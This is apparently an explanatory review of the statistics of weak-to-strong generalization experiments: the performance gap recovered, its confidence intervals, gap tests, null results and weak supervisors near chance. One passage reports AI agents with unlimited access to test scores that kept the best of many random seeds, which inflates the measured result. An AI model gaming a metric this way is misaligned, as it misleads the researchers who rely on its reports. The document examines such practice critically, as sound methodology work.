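# Diagnosing null and negative results in weak-to-strong experiments

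## How a weak-to-strong experiment works and what it reports

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a less capable model supplies the training labels for a more capable one. Researchers then score the more capable model on questions with known answers to see how much of its ability it shows despite the poorer labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the design as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves, which nobody could yet study directly.

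Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, its raters may be unable to check whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. Burns and colleagues tested whether an overseer who understands less than the model can still bring out what the model knows. They used a small model as the overseer and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. The tasks they chose have known correct answers, so the experimenter can see where the overseer went wrong, which nobody could do with a real superhuman system.

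A pretrained language model has learned to predict text from a very large collection, and in doing so has learned much that is relevant to tasks it has not yet been given. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of labelled examples so that the model's outputs fit a particular task. If the pretrained model already represents that task well, weak labels don't have to teach it anything new and only have to indicate which task the trainer intends. But the same labels also reflect how the overseer answers, including its mistakes, and a strong model could learn to predict the overseer's answers instead.

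### Three training runs

The procedure needs a task with correct labels and two pretrained models of different ability.

1. Fine-tune the smaller model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Run it on examples it has not seen and record its answers, which become the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune the larger model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels. The score of this copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task.

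The supervisor, the student and the ceiling copy then take the same test, on items that none of them met in training.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and had it label the second. They kept related items, such as those sharing a question or premise, in the same half. Otherwise, the supervisor could partly recall answers from its training, and its labels would be more accurate than those it could produce for new material. The procedure has changed little since. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) follow the same steps with openly available models in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

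### Labels and scores

Weak labels can be soft or hard. A soft label gives the supervisor's probability for each possible answer, such as 0.8 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect". A hard label keeps only the most likely answer. Hardening a label discards the supervisor's confidence, so probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 for "correct" both become "correct". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label was the move the supervisor rated most likely.

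The usual score is accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right. It means little without the chance level, the score a model could get without using the content of the items. On a two-way task with equal numbers of each answer, the chance level is 50%, but datasets are rarely balanced this way. If a researcher turns four-option questions into separate "is this answer correct?" items and keeps them all, "incorrect" is the right label for three in four items, so a model that always outputs "incorrect" scores 75%. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues kept as many right answers as wrong ones for each question, and dropped items at random from any class that made up more than 55% of a dataset.

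Some studies instead report ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model scores a randomly drawn positive item higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUC depends only on ranking, so it can disagree with accuracy from the same run. A model with a high AUC can have mediocre accuracy if its cut-off between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place. The research group EleutherAI used ROC AUC when it repeated the experiment with two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student.

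### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condensed the three test scores into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

The denominator is the capability gap, which is how much better the strong model does than the supervisor when both are trained on correct labels. The numerator is the part of that gap the student closes when trained only on weak labels. Theoretical papers often use errors instead of scores. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), for instance, divides the supervisor's error minus the student's by the supervisor's error minus the ceiling's. When the score is accuracy, this gives the same number, because switching to errors flips the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

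A small image-classification experiment in the 2023 paper shows the arithmetic. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which labelled photographs from ImageNet. The strong models were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/8, both pretrained on images without labels by a method called DINO. Burns and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

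| Strong model | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gain (points) | Gap (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |

(Dividing the rounded figures for ResNet-50 gives 57.7%; the published value is 57.8%.)

The vision transformer has the lower PGR even though it gained more from AlexNet's labels. It improved on AlexNet by 7.6 points, nearly twice as much as the ResNet, and ended up the better classifier. Its PGR is lower only because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher. PGR measures what share of a model's ability survives weak supervision, and the ResNet ranks first on that measure, but the transformer is still the better choice for someone who wants the most accurate classifier. A paper that reports PGR without the three scores behind it therefore leaves out which model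 performed best and how much each one improved.

Measures that sound similar can also give very different results. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "recovery" that starts from the student's score before any training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's score. In one of the paper's comparisons, an OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters labels multiple-choice questions for one with 13 billion. The supervisor scores 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, the student trained on unfiltered weak labels 74.7%, and the student trained on correct labels 81.2%. The paper's measure gives a recovery of 12% for this run, while the PGR formula gives 83%. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 81%, so training on the weak labels added only about 2 percentage points.

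### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues ran the procedure on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, though by very different margins.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Recovery stayed above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and it rose with the size of the student. Changing the training objective also increased recovery. An added term strengthened the student's own confident predictions even where these contradicted the label, and it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student.

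On chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best next move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language tasks they recovered more. Results were poorest on reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies a person preferred. Students usually recovered around 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%.

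Those models are old now, but results are still uneven across tasks. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 to label data for Qwen-14B. With this same pair of models, plain fine-tuning recovered 46% of the gap on science questions (SciQ), 21% on commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA) and 4% on yes/no questions about short passages (BoolQ).

### Reading the number

A PGR of 0 means that the student scored the same as its supervisor. EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly will have a PGR of 0, because it copies the supervisor's errors along with its correct answers. But a student can also match the supervisor's score while getting different items wrong, so a PGR of 0 alone does not establish that the student copied its supervisor.

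A value below 0 means the student did worse than the model that labelled its training data. Lang and colleagues found values between −8% and −16% on BoolQ for three modified training objectives, which are drops of about 2 to 4 accuracy points against a gap of 25. A negative value can be genuine. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervision has the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does worse in the second case because it can represent the supervisor's largest error and so inherits it. In the first case it cannot, and training filters the error out. Their proof covers only linear students, but it shows that a supervisor's score does not determine how well a student trained on its labels will do.

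Most published PGR values fall between 0 and 1, which appears to mean partial success. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports averages for 12 pairs of open models over 15 language tasks. The strong model's initial accuracy was 75.1%. The supervisor scored 4.1 points above that, the trained student 7.4 and the ceiling model 11.2, for a PGR of about 46%. On test items that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was correct 71.9% of the time. On items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time. The 46% therefore reflects both abilities the student shares with the ceiling model and some things it learned from the supervisor that the ceiling model lacked.

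That second group of items also explains how PGR can reach 1 or exceed it. A value of 1 appears to mean that weak labels served as well as correct ones, and a value above 1 that they served better. Values above 1 are possible because the ceiling is the score of one training run on one set of correct labels, not a true maximum. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student that got right everything that either the ceiling model or the supervisor did would score 14.1 points above the starting accuracy instead of 11.2. Small overshoots occur in practice. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, students trained with one method finished on average 0.11 points above the reference models that had correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students only on the weak labels that a separate classifier judged reliable, and in one of eight multiple-choice settings these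 students did significantly better than students given the same number of correct labels. The researchers attribute this partly to the filter favouring easier examples.

All these readings assume that the ceiling is above the supervisor's score and that the three scores are exact, though each score comes from a finite test and a particular training run.

### Informative and uninformative nulls

A null result is a student score indistinguishable from the supervisor's, and a negative result is a student score below it. Either may mean that weak supervision failed. The near-zero figures for chess could mean that, or they could mean that the smallest models play too badly for their labels to help any student. Which reading is right depends on what scores the experiment would have produced if weak supervision did work. The null result is informative only if those scores would have been clearly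 higher, however carefully the researchers ran the experiment.

One of the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues produced an informative null result. They added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's verdict, so the student could match its training labels by copying that verdict. Average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with around 0.2 on the original prompts. Since the same tasks had produced a gain with the original prompts, the obvious explanation for its disappearance is the one thing the experimenters changed, which was how easy the supervisor was to copy.

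On four of the datasets in the EleutherAI replication, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 ROC AUC, so complete success and complete failure of weak supervision would have differed by less than 0.001. EleutherAI called these datasets uninformative and left them out of its other results.

Any of three conditions makes a null result uninformative. The supervisor may perform at or near chance, so its labels carry almost no information about the task. The strong model may already score near the maximum, so saturation hides any improvement. Or the supervisor and the strong model may be equally able at the task, leaving no gap for the student to recover.

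A researcher can check for all of them before training a student, because the supervisor's score and the ceiling come from the first and third runs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their models for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* partly this way, looking for a substantial gap and a weak model that did better than random.

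## How precisely the recovered fraction can be measured

PGR is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling model's gain over the supervisor, so an error in the supervisor's score affects both. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.70, the student 0.74 and the ceiling model 0.90, which gives a PGR of 0.2. If the supervisor had scored 0.71 by chance, the PGR would be 0.16. If the three scores are instead 0.70, 0.704 and 0.72, the PGR is again 0.2, but with the supervisor at 0.71 it would be −0.6. An error of one percentage point is ordinary on a test of 1,000 items, so we can't tell from the second experiment whether the student modestly succeeded or clearly failed.

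### The standard error of PGR

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its error, measured as the standard deviation of the scores the same model would get on many tests of the same length. For items scored right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent items. At an accuracy of 0.70 on 1,000 items, it is about 1.4 percentage points.

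Write W, S and C for the scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling model. The student's gain is G = S − W, the capability gap is D = C − W, and PGR is R = G/D. If the measured gain is off by a small amount g and the measured gap by d, the ratio is off by about (g − R·d)/D. Squaring this and averaging over many repetitions gives the approximate variance of PGR, which is the square of its standard error:

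SE(R)² ≈ [Var(G) + R²·Var(D) − 2R·Cov(G, D)] / D²

Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. The last term in the bracket is the covariance, which measures how far the errors in the gain and the gap move together. They do so because W appears in both, and a supervisor score that is too high shrinks both. If the errors in the three scores are independent of one another, Cov(G, D) equals Var(W), and the formula simplifies:

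SE(R)² ≈ [Var(S) + (1 − R)²·Var(W) + R²·Var(C)] / D²

The two experiments above, with 1,000 test items and independent errors, work out as follows.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, student, ceiling | 0.70, 0.74, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.704, 0.72 |
| PGR | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Square root of the bracket | 0.0182 | 0.0187 |
| Capability gap | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of PGR | 0.09 | 0.94 |

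The noise in the scores is almost the same in both columns. The tenfold difference in the standard error comes from dividing by a gap one tenth the size.

The simplified formula also shows which scores most need to be measured precisely. At a PGR of 0.2, the variance of the ceiling has a weight of only 0.04, compared with 0.64 for the supervisor and 1 for the student. Near a PGR of 1, the supervisor's weight is close to 0 and the ceiling's is close to 1. Leaving out the covariance overstates the error when PGR is positive (0.10 instead of 0.09 in the wide-gap case). When PGR is negative, the covariance term changes sign, so leaving it out understates the error and makes a negative result look more certain than it is.

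### Fieller's interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The usual shortcut is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the narrow gap, this gives a range from −1.6 to 2.0. This range is too wide to be useful, and it still understates the uncertainty, because the delta method assumes that errors in the gap are small compared with the gap itself.

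Fieller's method, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s, avoids that assumption. It takes each candidate value ρ for the true PGR and checks whether the data are compatible with it. If ρ is the true ratio, then G − ρD should be zero apart from noise. The interval keeps every ρ for which

|G − ρD| ≤ 1.96 × SE(G − ρD)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in ρ. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, sets out its three possible outcomes:

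- If the gap differs significantly from zero, the result is an ordinary interval with two ends, though not usually symmetric about the estimate.
- If the gap does not differ significantly from zero but the data still rule out some ratios, the result is everything outside a middle range, running to infinity in both directions.
- If neither the gap nor the gain is clear enough to rule out any ratio, the result is the whole number line.

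*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows geometrically why Fieller's interval can be unbounded. If the gap is plotted horizontally and the gain vertically, the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point, and the uncertainty forms an ellipse around that point. Fieller's interval contains the slopes of all lines from the origin that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where the gap is zero, these lines can be arbitrarily steep. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line from the origin meets it, so the interval includes every possible ratio.

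For the wide gap, Fieller's interval runs from 0.004 to 0.37, close to the delta method's 0.02 to 0.38. For the narrow gap, it includes every possible PGR, and a better calculation would not change that. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always returns finite limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The methods can also disagree widely in practice. In one published dataset that Franz reanalysed, where the denominator was only just significant, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave one below 10.

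### Scoring every model on the same items

The figures so far assume that the errors in the three scores are independent, as if each model had taken a different test. Normally all three models answer the same items, and the same items tend to be hard for all of them. A test with unusually many hard items therefore lowers all three scores together, but changes the differences between them much less. A paired comparison takes this into account by calculating the differences item by item.

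For PGR, the calculation needs one number per item. Let w, s and c be 1 or 0 according to whether the supervisor, student and ceiling model got the item right, and compute

e = s − w − R(c − w)

The standard error of PGR is then approximately the standard deviation of e, divided by √n and by the gap. This accounts for every covariance among the three models. If the item scores of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 0.09 to 0.06 for the wide gap and from 0.94 to 0.66 for the narrow one. Pairing needs no extra data, and Miller recommends it wherever possible, but PGR is still too imprecise to be useful when the gap is two points. For studies with several students, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's two-model formula to any number of models that answer the same questions.

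Items that come in groups carry less information than the same number of independent items. Miller found that the standard error for one model's score on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, tripled when the calculation accounted for the grouping. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. Weak-to-strong researchers often create such groups by turning one multiple-choice question into several yes/no items, as Burns and colleagues did. Treating the question or passage as the unit of analysis corrects for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does so with paraphrases of the same question, and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

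The bootstrap gives the same information and applies more generally. The researcher draws items at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, keeping all three models' answers to each item together. The researcher then computes PGR on the new set and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, but it is useful for ROC AUC, which is not an average over items, and for medians across datasets. An ordinary bootstrap interval for PGR always has finite ends, so it fails for narrow gaps just as the delta method does. Franz recommends a version by Hwang that bootstraps G − ρD divided by its standard error, then solves for ρ as Fieller's method does.

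### Variation between training runs

Resampling items treats the three trained models as fixed. But retraining the same student with a different random seed changes the order of the examples and any randomly initialised weights, so the student's score will change too. A claim about a training method has to allow for this variation between runs.

If each model's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and the researcher trains each model once, the standard error in the wide-gap case rises from 0.09 to 0.11. With paired items it rises from 0.06 to 0.09, and seeds account for half of the variance. A longer test doesn't reduce the seed variance, but averaging over five seeds cuts it to a fifth of its size. The cleanest way to do this is to repeat the whole procedure for each seed, including the supervisor and its labels, because students trained on one supervisor's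 labels all share the chance variation from that supervisor's seed.

Counting five seeds on 1,000 items as 5,000 independent observations is a mistake. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of a similar mistake. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, resampling the answers without retraining the models. Treating the 495 results per model as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

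Whether the total error should include item error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on one fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, points out that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. For the fixed benchmark, the choice of items adds no error, so the total includes only the variation between runs. Most weak-to-strong papers draw conclusions about a kind of task, so they need to include both sources of error.

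Selecting the best seed is a worse mistake than ignoring variation between seeds. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods, with unlimited access to test scores. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. A PGR selected this way is biased upward by the luck of the best seed, and computing a standard error afterwards does not remove that bias.

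### A gap test before any PGR

Whether PGR is measurable depends mostly on the gap, which a researcher can estimate before training a student. The gap test compares the gap with its own standard error:

D / SE(D) ≥ k

SE(D) should be the paired standard error and include variation between seeds. The researcher fixes the multiple k in advance. At k = 1.96, Fieller's 95% interval is guaranteed to be bounded on both sides. Franz's simulations support a stricter value of 3, above which the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap are also reliable.

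A gap of three standard errors makes the interval trustworthy but not narrow. When PGR is near zero, its standard error is roughly SE(G)/D, and SE(G) is usually about as large as SE(D), so a gap of three standard errors gives PGR a standard error of about a third. Reducing that to 0.1 takes a gap of about ten standard errors. If the errors are independent, the wide gap above is 11.5 times its standard error, well over the threshold of 3, while the narrow gap is only 0.99 times its standard error. It would take about 9,300 test items to bring the narrow gap up to three standard errors, and about 88,000 to bring the standard error of its PGR down to 0.1. Finding a different pair of models is usually easier.

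Gaps that pass the gap test are more likely to be ones that chance has exaggerated. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its interval is bounded, the true confidence level of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low. To reduce these problems, researchers can run the gap test on a separate set of items from those used for PGR and publish the three raw scores for every dataset that fails.

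### Dropping datasets after seeing the results

A fixed gap test excludes datasets regardless of how the student performed. Excluding them afterwards because the PGR "looks noisy" can bias the average upward. Suppose weak supervision recovers nothing on any of ten datasets, and each PGR has a standard error of 0.2. If the researcher drops the two lowest values, the average of the other eight will be about 0.06 instead of 0, a spurious gain as large as the standard error of the ten-dataset average. Dropping negative values is especially tempting because a PGR below zero looks like a malfunction.

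Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, show a workable way to handle exclusions. They had five scoring measures for a 253-item test and suspected that some couldn't distinguish between the models. Before ranking anything, they set three requirements: enough room above the score of a trivial guesser, at least 50 items in the class that determined the score, and differences between models at least as large as the noise. They excluded the two measures that failed, regardless of how this affected the ranking. EleutherAI left out datasets on which all the models scored near the maximum, which is easier to defend than a judgement about individual PGRs, though a threshold announced beforehand would be stronger still.

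### Mean, median and pooled PGR

Papers usually summarise PGR over several datasets, and the method of averaging can change the conclusion. The following scores are invented, in accuracy points.

| Dataset | Gap | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| B | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.00 |

The median PGR is 0.30, and the pooled PGR, the total gain divided by the total gap, is 0.33. The mean is −0.33, which suggests that weak supervision does harm, but it is negative only because of dataset E. On that dataset the student fell 1.5 points short of its supervisor, which could easily be chance on 1,000 items.

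Averaging PGR over more datasets doesn't reliably make the estimate more precise. If the numerator and denominator are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of a thousand such ratios varies exactly as much as a single one. A mean PGR is therefore reliable only if the gap in every dataset is far from zero.

Burns and colleagues used the median for their 22 language tasks. Extreme values have little effect on it, but it doesn't account for how precisely each PGR was measured, and it can hide a minority of datasets on which the method really fails. In Franz's simulations, trimming extreme values before averaging ratios made the averages less variable but did not remove their bias.

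Pooling averages the noise before dividing, so it is the most stable of the three, and Fieller's method applies to it directly. The 46% derived earlier from the averages of Goel and colleagues is a pooled figure. Pooling weights each dataset in proportion to its gap, so A counts forty times as much as E. Pooled PGR therefore estimates the share of all recoverable points that were recovered, which can differ from the typical share on a task. If the method works well on large gaps and badly on small ones, pooled and median PGR will disagree even with perfect measurements. Pooled PGR with its interval is the better headline figure, provided the scores for each dataset are reported beside it.

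Some questions can be answered without a ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) compared PGR across different supervisors and concluded that the variations offered no meaningful insight. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports how many points each student falls short of the ceiling. On test data from a different source than the training data, the shortfall averaged 5.45 points for the best method and 6.27 to 8.05 for the others. A difference in points remains stable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, but it doesn't show what share of the possible improvement the student achieved.

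### "Not significant" and "near zero"

In the narrow-gap experiment, the student gained 0.4 points with a standard error of 2 points, which gives a 95% interval from −3.6 to 4.4 points. Since the whole gap is 2 points, the data are compatible with both no recovery and full recovery. The result is therefore not evidence that weak supervision failed.

Researchers can calculate this limit before an experiment as the smallest detectable effect, which is the true difference that a test would find significant with a chosen probability (the test's power), usually 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, it equals 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed for significance and 0.84 for 80% power. With independent errors, the smallest detectable gain in both experiments above is nearly 6 points. For the narrow gap, that is almost three times the largest gain anyone could expect. For the wide gap,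 it corresponds to a PGR of 0.28, so a true PGR of 0.2 would come out as "not significant" about half the time. Pairing, with a correlation of 0.5, lowers the smallest detectable gain to 4 points, or a PGR of 0.2 for the wide gap.

This quantity is easy to confuse with the threshold for significance. Chang and colleagues put the smallest detectable difference on their 253 items at 5 to 7 points, if exactly one of two models is right on 20 to 30% of the items. The formula gives about 8 to 10 points. An observed difference of 5 to 7 points is roughly the minimum for significance, so a true difference of that size would miss the threshold about half the time.

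Under current guidance, evaluators should do this calculation at the planning stage. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators to use power analysis when they choose a test and to weigh the number of items against their budget. *evalci* (2026), a software library, computes the number of items needed and can allow for the same items being hard for both models. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when a paper tests 22 datasets separately, since about one will look significant by chance at the 5% level. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number to about 730. It also scores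 models by the probability they give the right answer. Right-or-wrong scores are noisier, and if exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of items, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,740 questions.

Showing that an effect is near zero takes a different test, called equivalence testing. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest effect that would count as negligible, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Researchers usually declare equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. *A Calibrated Instrument* also fixes its margins in advance, so a researcher can't widen them to fit the result.

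Suppose the gap is 20 points and the researcher counts a PGR between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible, which means a gain or loss of up to 2 points. The student scores 0.3 points above the supervisor, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of items. With 1,000 items, the 90% interval for the gain runs from −2.0 to 2.6 points, so the gain is neither significant nor shown to be negligible. With 5,000 items, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.3 points, which is inside the margin, so the researcher can conclude that weak supervision recovered almost nothing. (This assumes the gap is known exactly. If the gap is estimated, the 90% Fieller interval for PGR has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.) If the true gain is zero, the researcher needs about 4,300 items for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion, before allowing for variation between seeds.

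## Weak supervisors at or near chance

A supervisor that is only guessing passes the gap test easily. If it scores 50% on a balanced two-way task and the ceiling model scores 90%, the gap is 40 points. But the student can't learn the task from guesses, so even a precisely measured PGR of zero would show only that the researcher chose an uninformative supervisor.

### What counts as chance

A supervisor is at chance if its labels are statistically independent of the correct answers. On a two-way task, it answers "yes" just as often when the correct answer is "no" as when it is "yes". Ordinary accuracy can hide this, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items, is exactly 50% for such a supervisor.

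The table gives invented figures for four supervisors on two-way tasks where half the items are hard.

| Supervisor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information anywhere | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Small real signal | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Guesses on hard items only | 70% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Apparent skill from class imbalance | 58% | 50% | 58% | 58% |

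In the last row, 60% of the correct answers are "yes", and the supervisor says "yes" 90% of the time regardless of the item, so it scores 58% with no ability. This can matter in real datasets such as BoolQ, where about 62% of the answers in the original data are "yes". If a test set kept that balance, always answering "yes" would score within three points of the 64.9% that the GPT-2 supervisor of Lang and colleagues scored on BoolQ.

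Distinguishing a supervisor slightly above chance from one at chance depends mostly on the number of test items. Near 50%, the standard error of accuracy on n items is 0.5/√n, so it takes about 2,400 items for the 95% interval around a measured accuracy of 52% to exclude 50%. With 1,000 items, the interval runs from 48.9% to 55.1%. Detecting a true accuracy of 52% with 80% power takes about 4,900 items. Researchers can usually get that many by scoring the weak labels used to train the student, because those items also have known answers. Lang and colleagues sampled up to 20,000 items per task and split them in half, which leaves up to 10,000 weak labels to score. With 10,000, the margin of error is one point.

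Showing that a supervisor has no information is harder. An equivalence test with a margin of one point either side of 50% needs about 21,000 items for 80% power, and it tests only average accuracy. A supervisor that is right on 70% of easy items and 30% of hard ones can also average 50%, but its labels become useful once the researcher drops the hard items. A badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no" can also hide skill that ROC AUC would reveal. The evidence for "no information" is therefore convincing only if balanced accuracy stays near 50% and AUC near 0.5 within each topic and difficulty level.

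To find a supervisor that guesses only on hard items, the researcher needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the supervisor's answers. If items are classed as hard because the supervisor got them wrong, its accuracy on them is zero by construction. Burns and colleagues rated the difficulty of each language item by the smallest model that consistently answered it correctly after training on correct labels. The item counts above apply to the hard items alone.

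### How random errors weaken labels

Write the correct answer to an item as y, which is either +1 or −1. Suppose each weak label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the item. The average label for that item is then

(1 − e)·y + e·(−y) = (1 − 2e)·y

Random errors shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2e but don't shrink the scatter of the individual labels. When e is near one half, each label has a standard deviation of almost 1. Averaging over n labels divides the scatter by √n, so keeping the same ratio of signal to scatter takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

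| Label accuracy | 1 − 2e | Labels needed, as a multiple | Rough worth of 10,000 weak labels, in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 3 | 3,600 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 | 400 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 625 | 16 |

Angluin and Laird (1988) derived the same factor differently in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees with a share e of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a share d of the items disagrees with a share e + d(1 − 2e). At 52% label accuracy, the true rule disagrees with 48% of labels and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the items disagrees with 48.4%. The learner needs enough labels to detect that 0.4-point difference, which would be 10 points if the labels were correct. If e is exactly one half, every rule disagrees with half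 the labels and the choice is arbitrary.

Supervisors often make one kind of mistake more than the other. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) lets the error rate differ between positive items (ρ₊) and negative items (ρ₋). The signal is then multiplied by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so balanced accuracy is the figure to look up in the table. For the supervisor that answers "yes" 90% of the time, the two error rates are 0.1 and 0.9, and the factor is zero. Natarajan and colleagues also corrected the training objective for known error rates and reached over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. One of their corrections divides by the same factor, so it magnifies the noise near chance.

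These results assume that errors are random within each class. Burns and colleagues created such errors in science questions from SciQ by flipping correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as those of their weak models. They then trained linear classifiers on a larger model's internal features, using these labels, and the classifiers became substantially more accurate than the labels. Most of the benefit disappeared when the labels came from an equally accurate supervisor that the student could imitate exactly.

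Real models break the assumption because their errors depend on the item. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, both truly positive. Item a makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time. Item b makes up the other 90% and gets the wrong label 48% of the time. The average error rate is 49.2%, so the labels are slightly better than chance. The true rule, "both are positive", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but the false rule, "only b is positive", disagrees with only 47.2%, so more labels make the learner more likely to choose the false rule.

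Random errors can also cause particular training methods to fail. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes a proof by Long and Servedio that minimising certain standard convex losses can yield a classifier close to random guessing, even if the errors are equally likely on every item. The multiples in the table are therefore a guide to how much information the labels contain, but a given student may extract less of it.

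### A proof that near-guesses can be enough

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can approach perfect accuracy while its supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%. Their supervisor's errors depend on the items, and their student is able to copy the supervisor exactly, so neither random errors nor an inability to imitate explains the result. The proof concerns linear models in an idealised setting:

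1. Each item is a long list of normally distributed features, and the correct answer is the sign of one hidden direction among them. That direction stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's.
2. The supervisor trains on n correct labels. It has far more features than labels, and it takes the smallest weights that fit every label. These weights contain a little of the true direction and a lot of irrelevant ones.
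3. The supervisor labels m new items, where m = n^u and u is greater than 1. The student fits all these labels in the same way, using its own features.
4. On a new item, the student's output is proportional to λx + g, where x is the true signal and g is independent noise of the same size. Its accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π.

A λ of 0.063 gives 52% accuracy, a λ of 1 gives 75%, and a λ of 10 gives 97%. The same formula applies to the supervisor, whose λ shrinks towards zero as n grows, but at any finite n its labels are still right slightly more often than chance. The irrelevant part of the supervisor's weights is spread thinly over many features, and the student's features emphasise the true direction, so as weak labels accumulate, the part of the student's weights along that direction grows faster than the rest.

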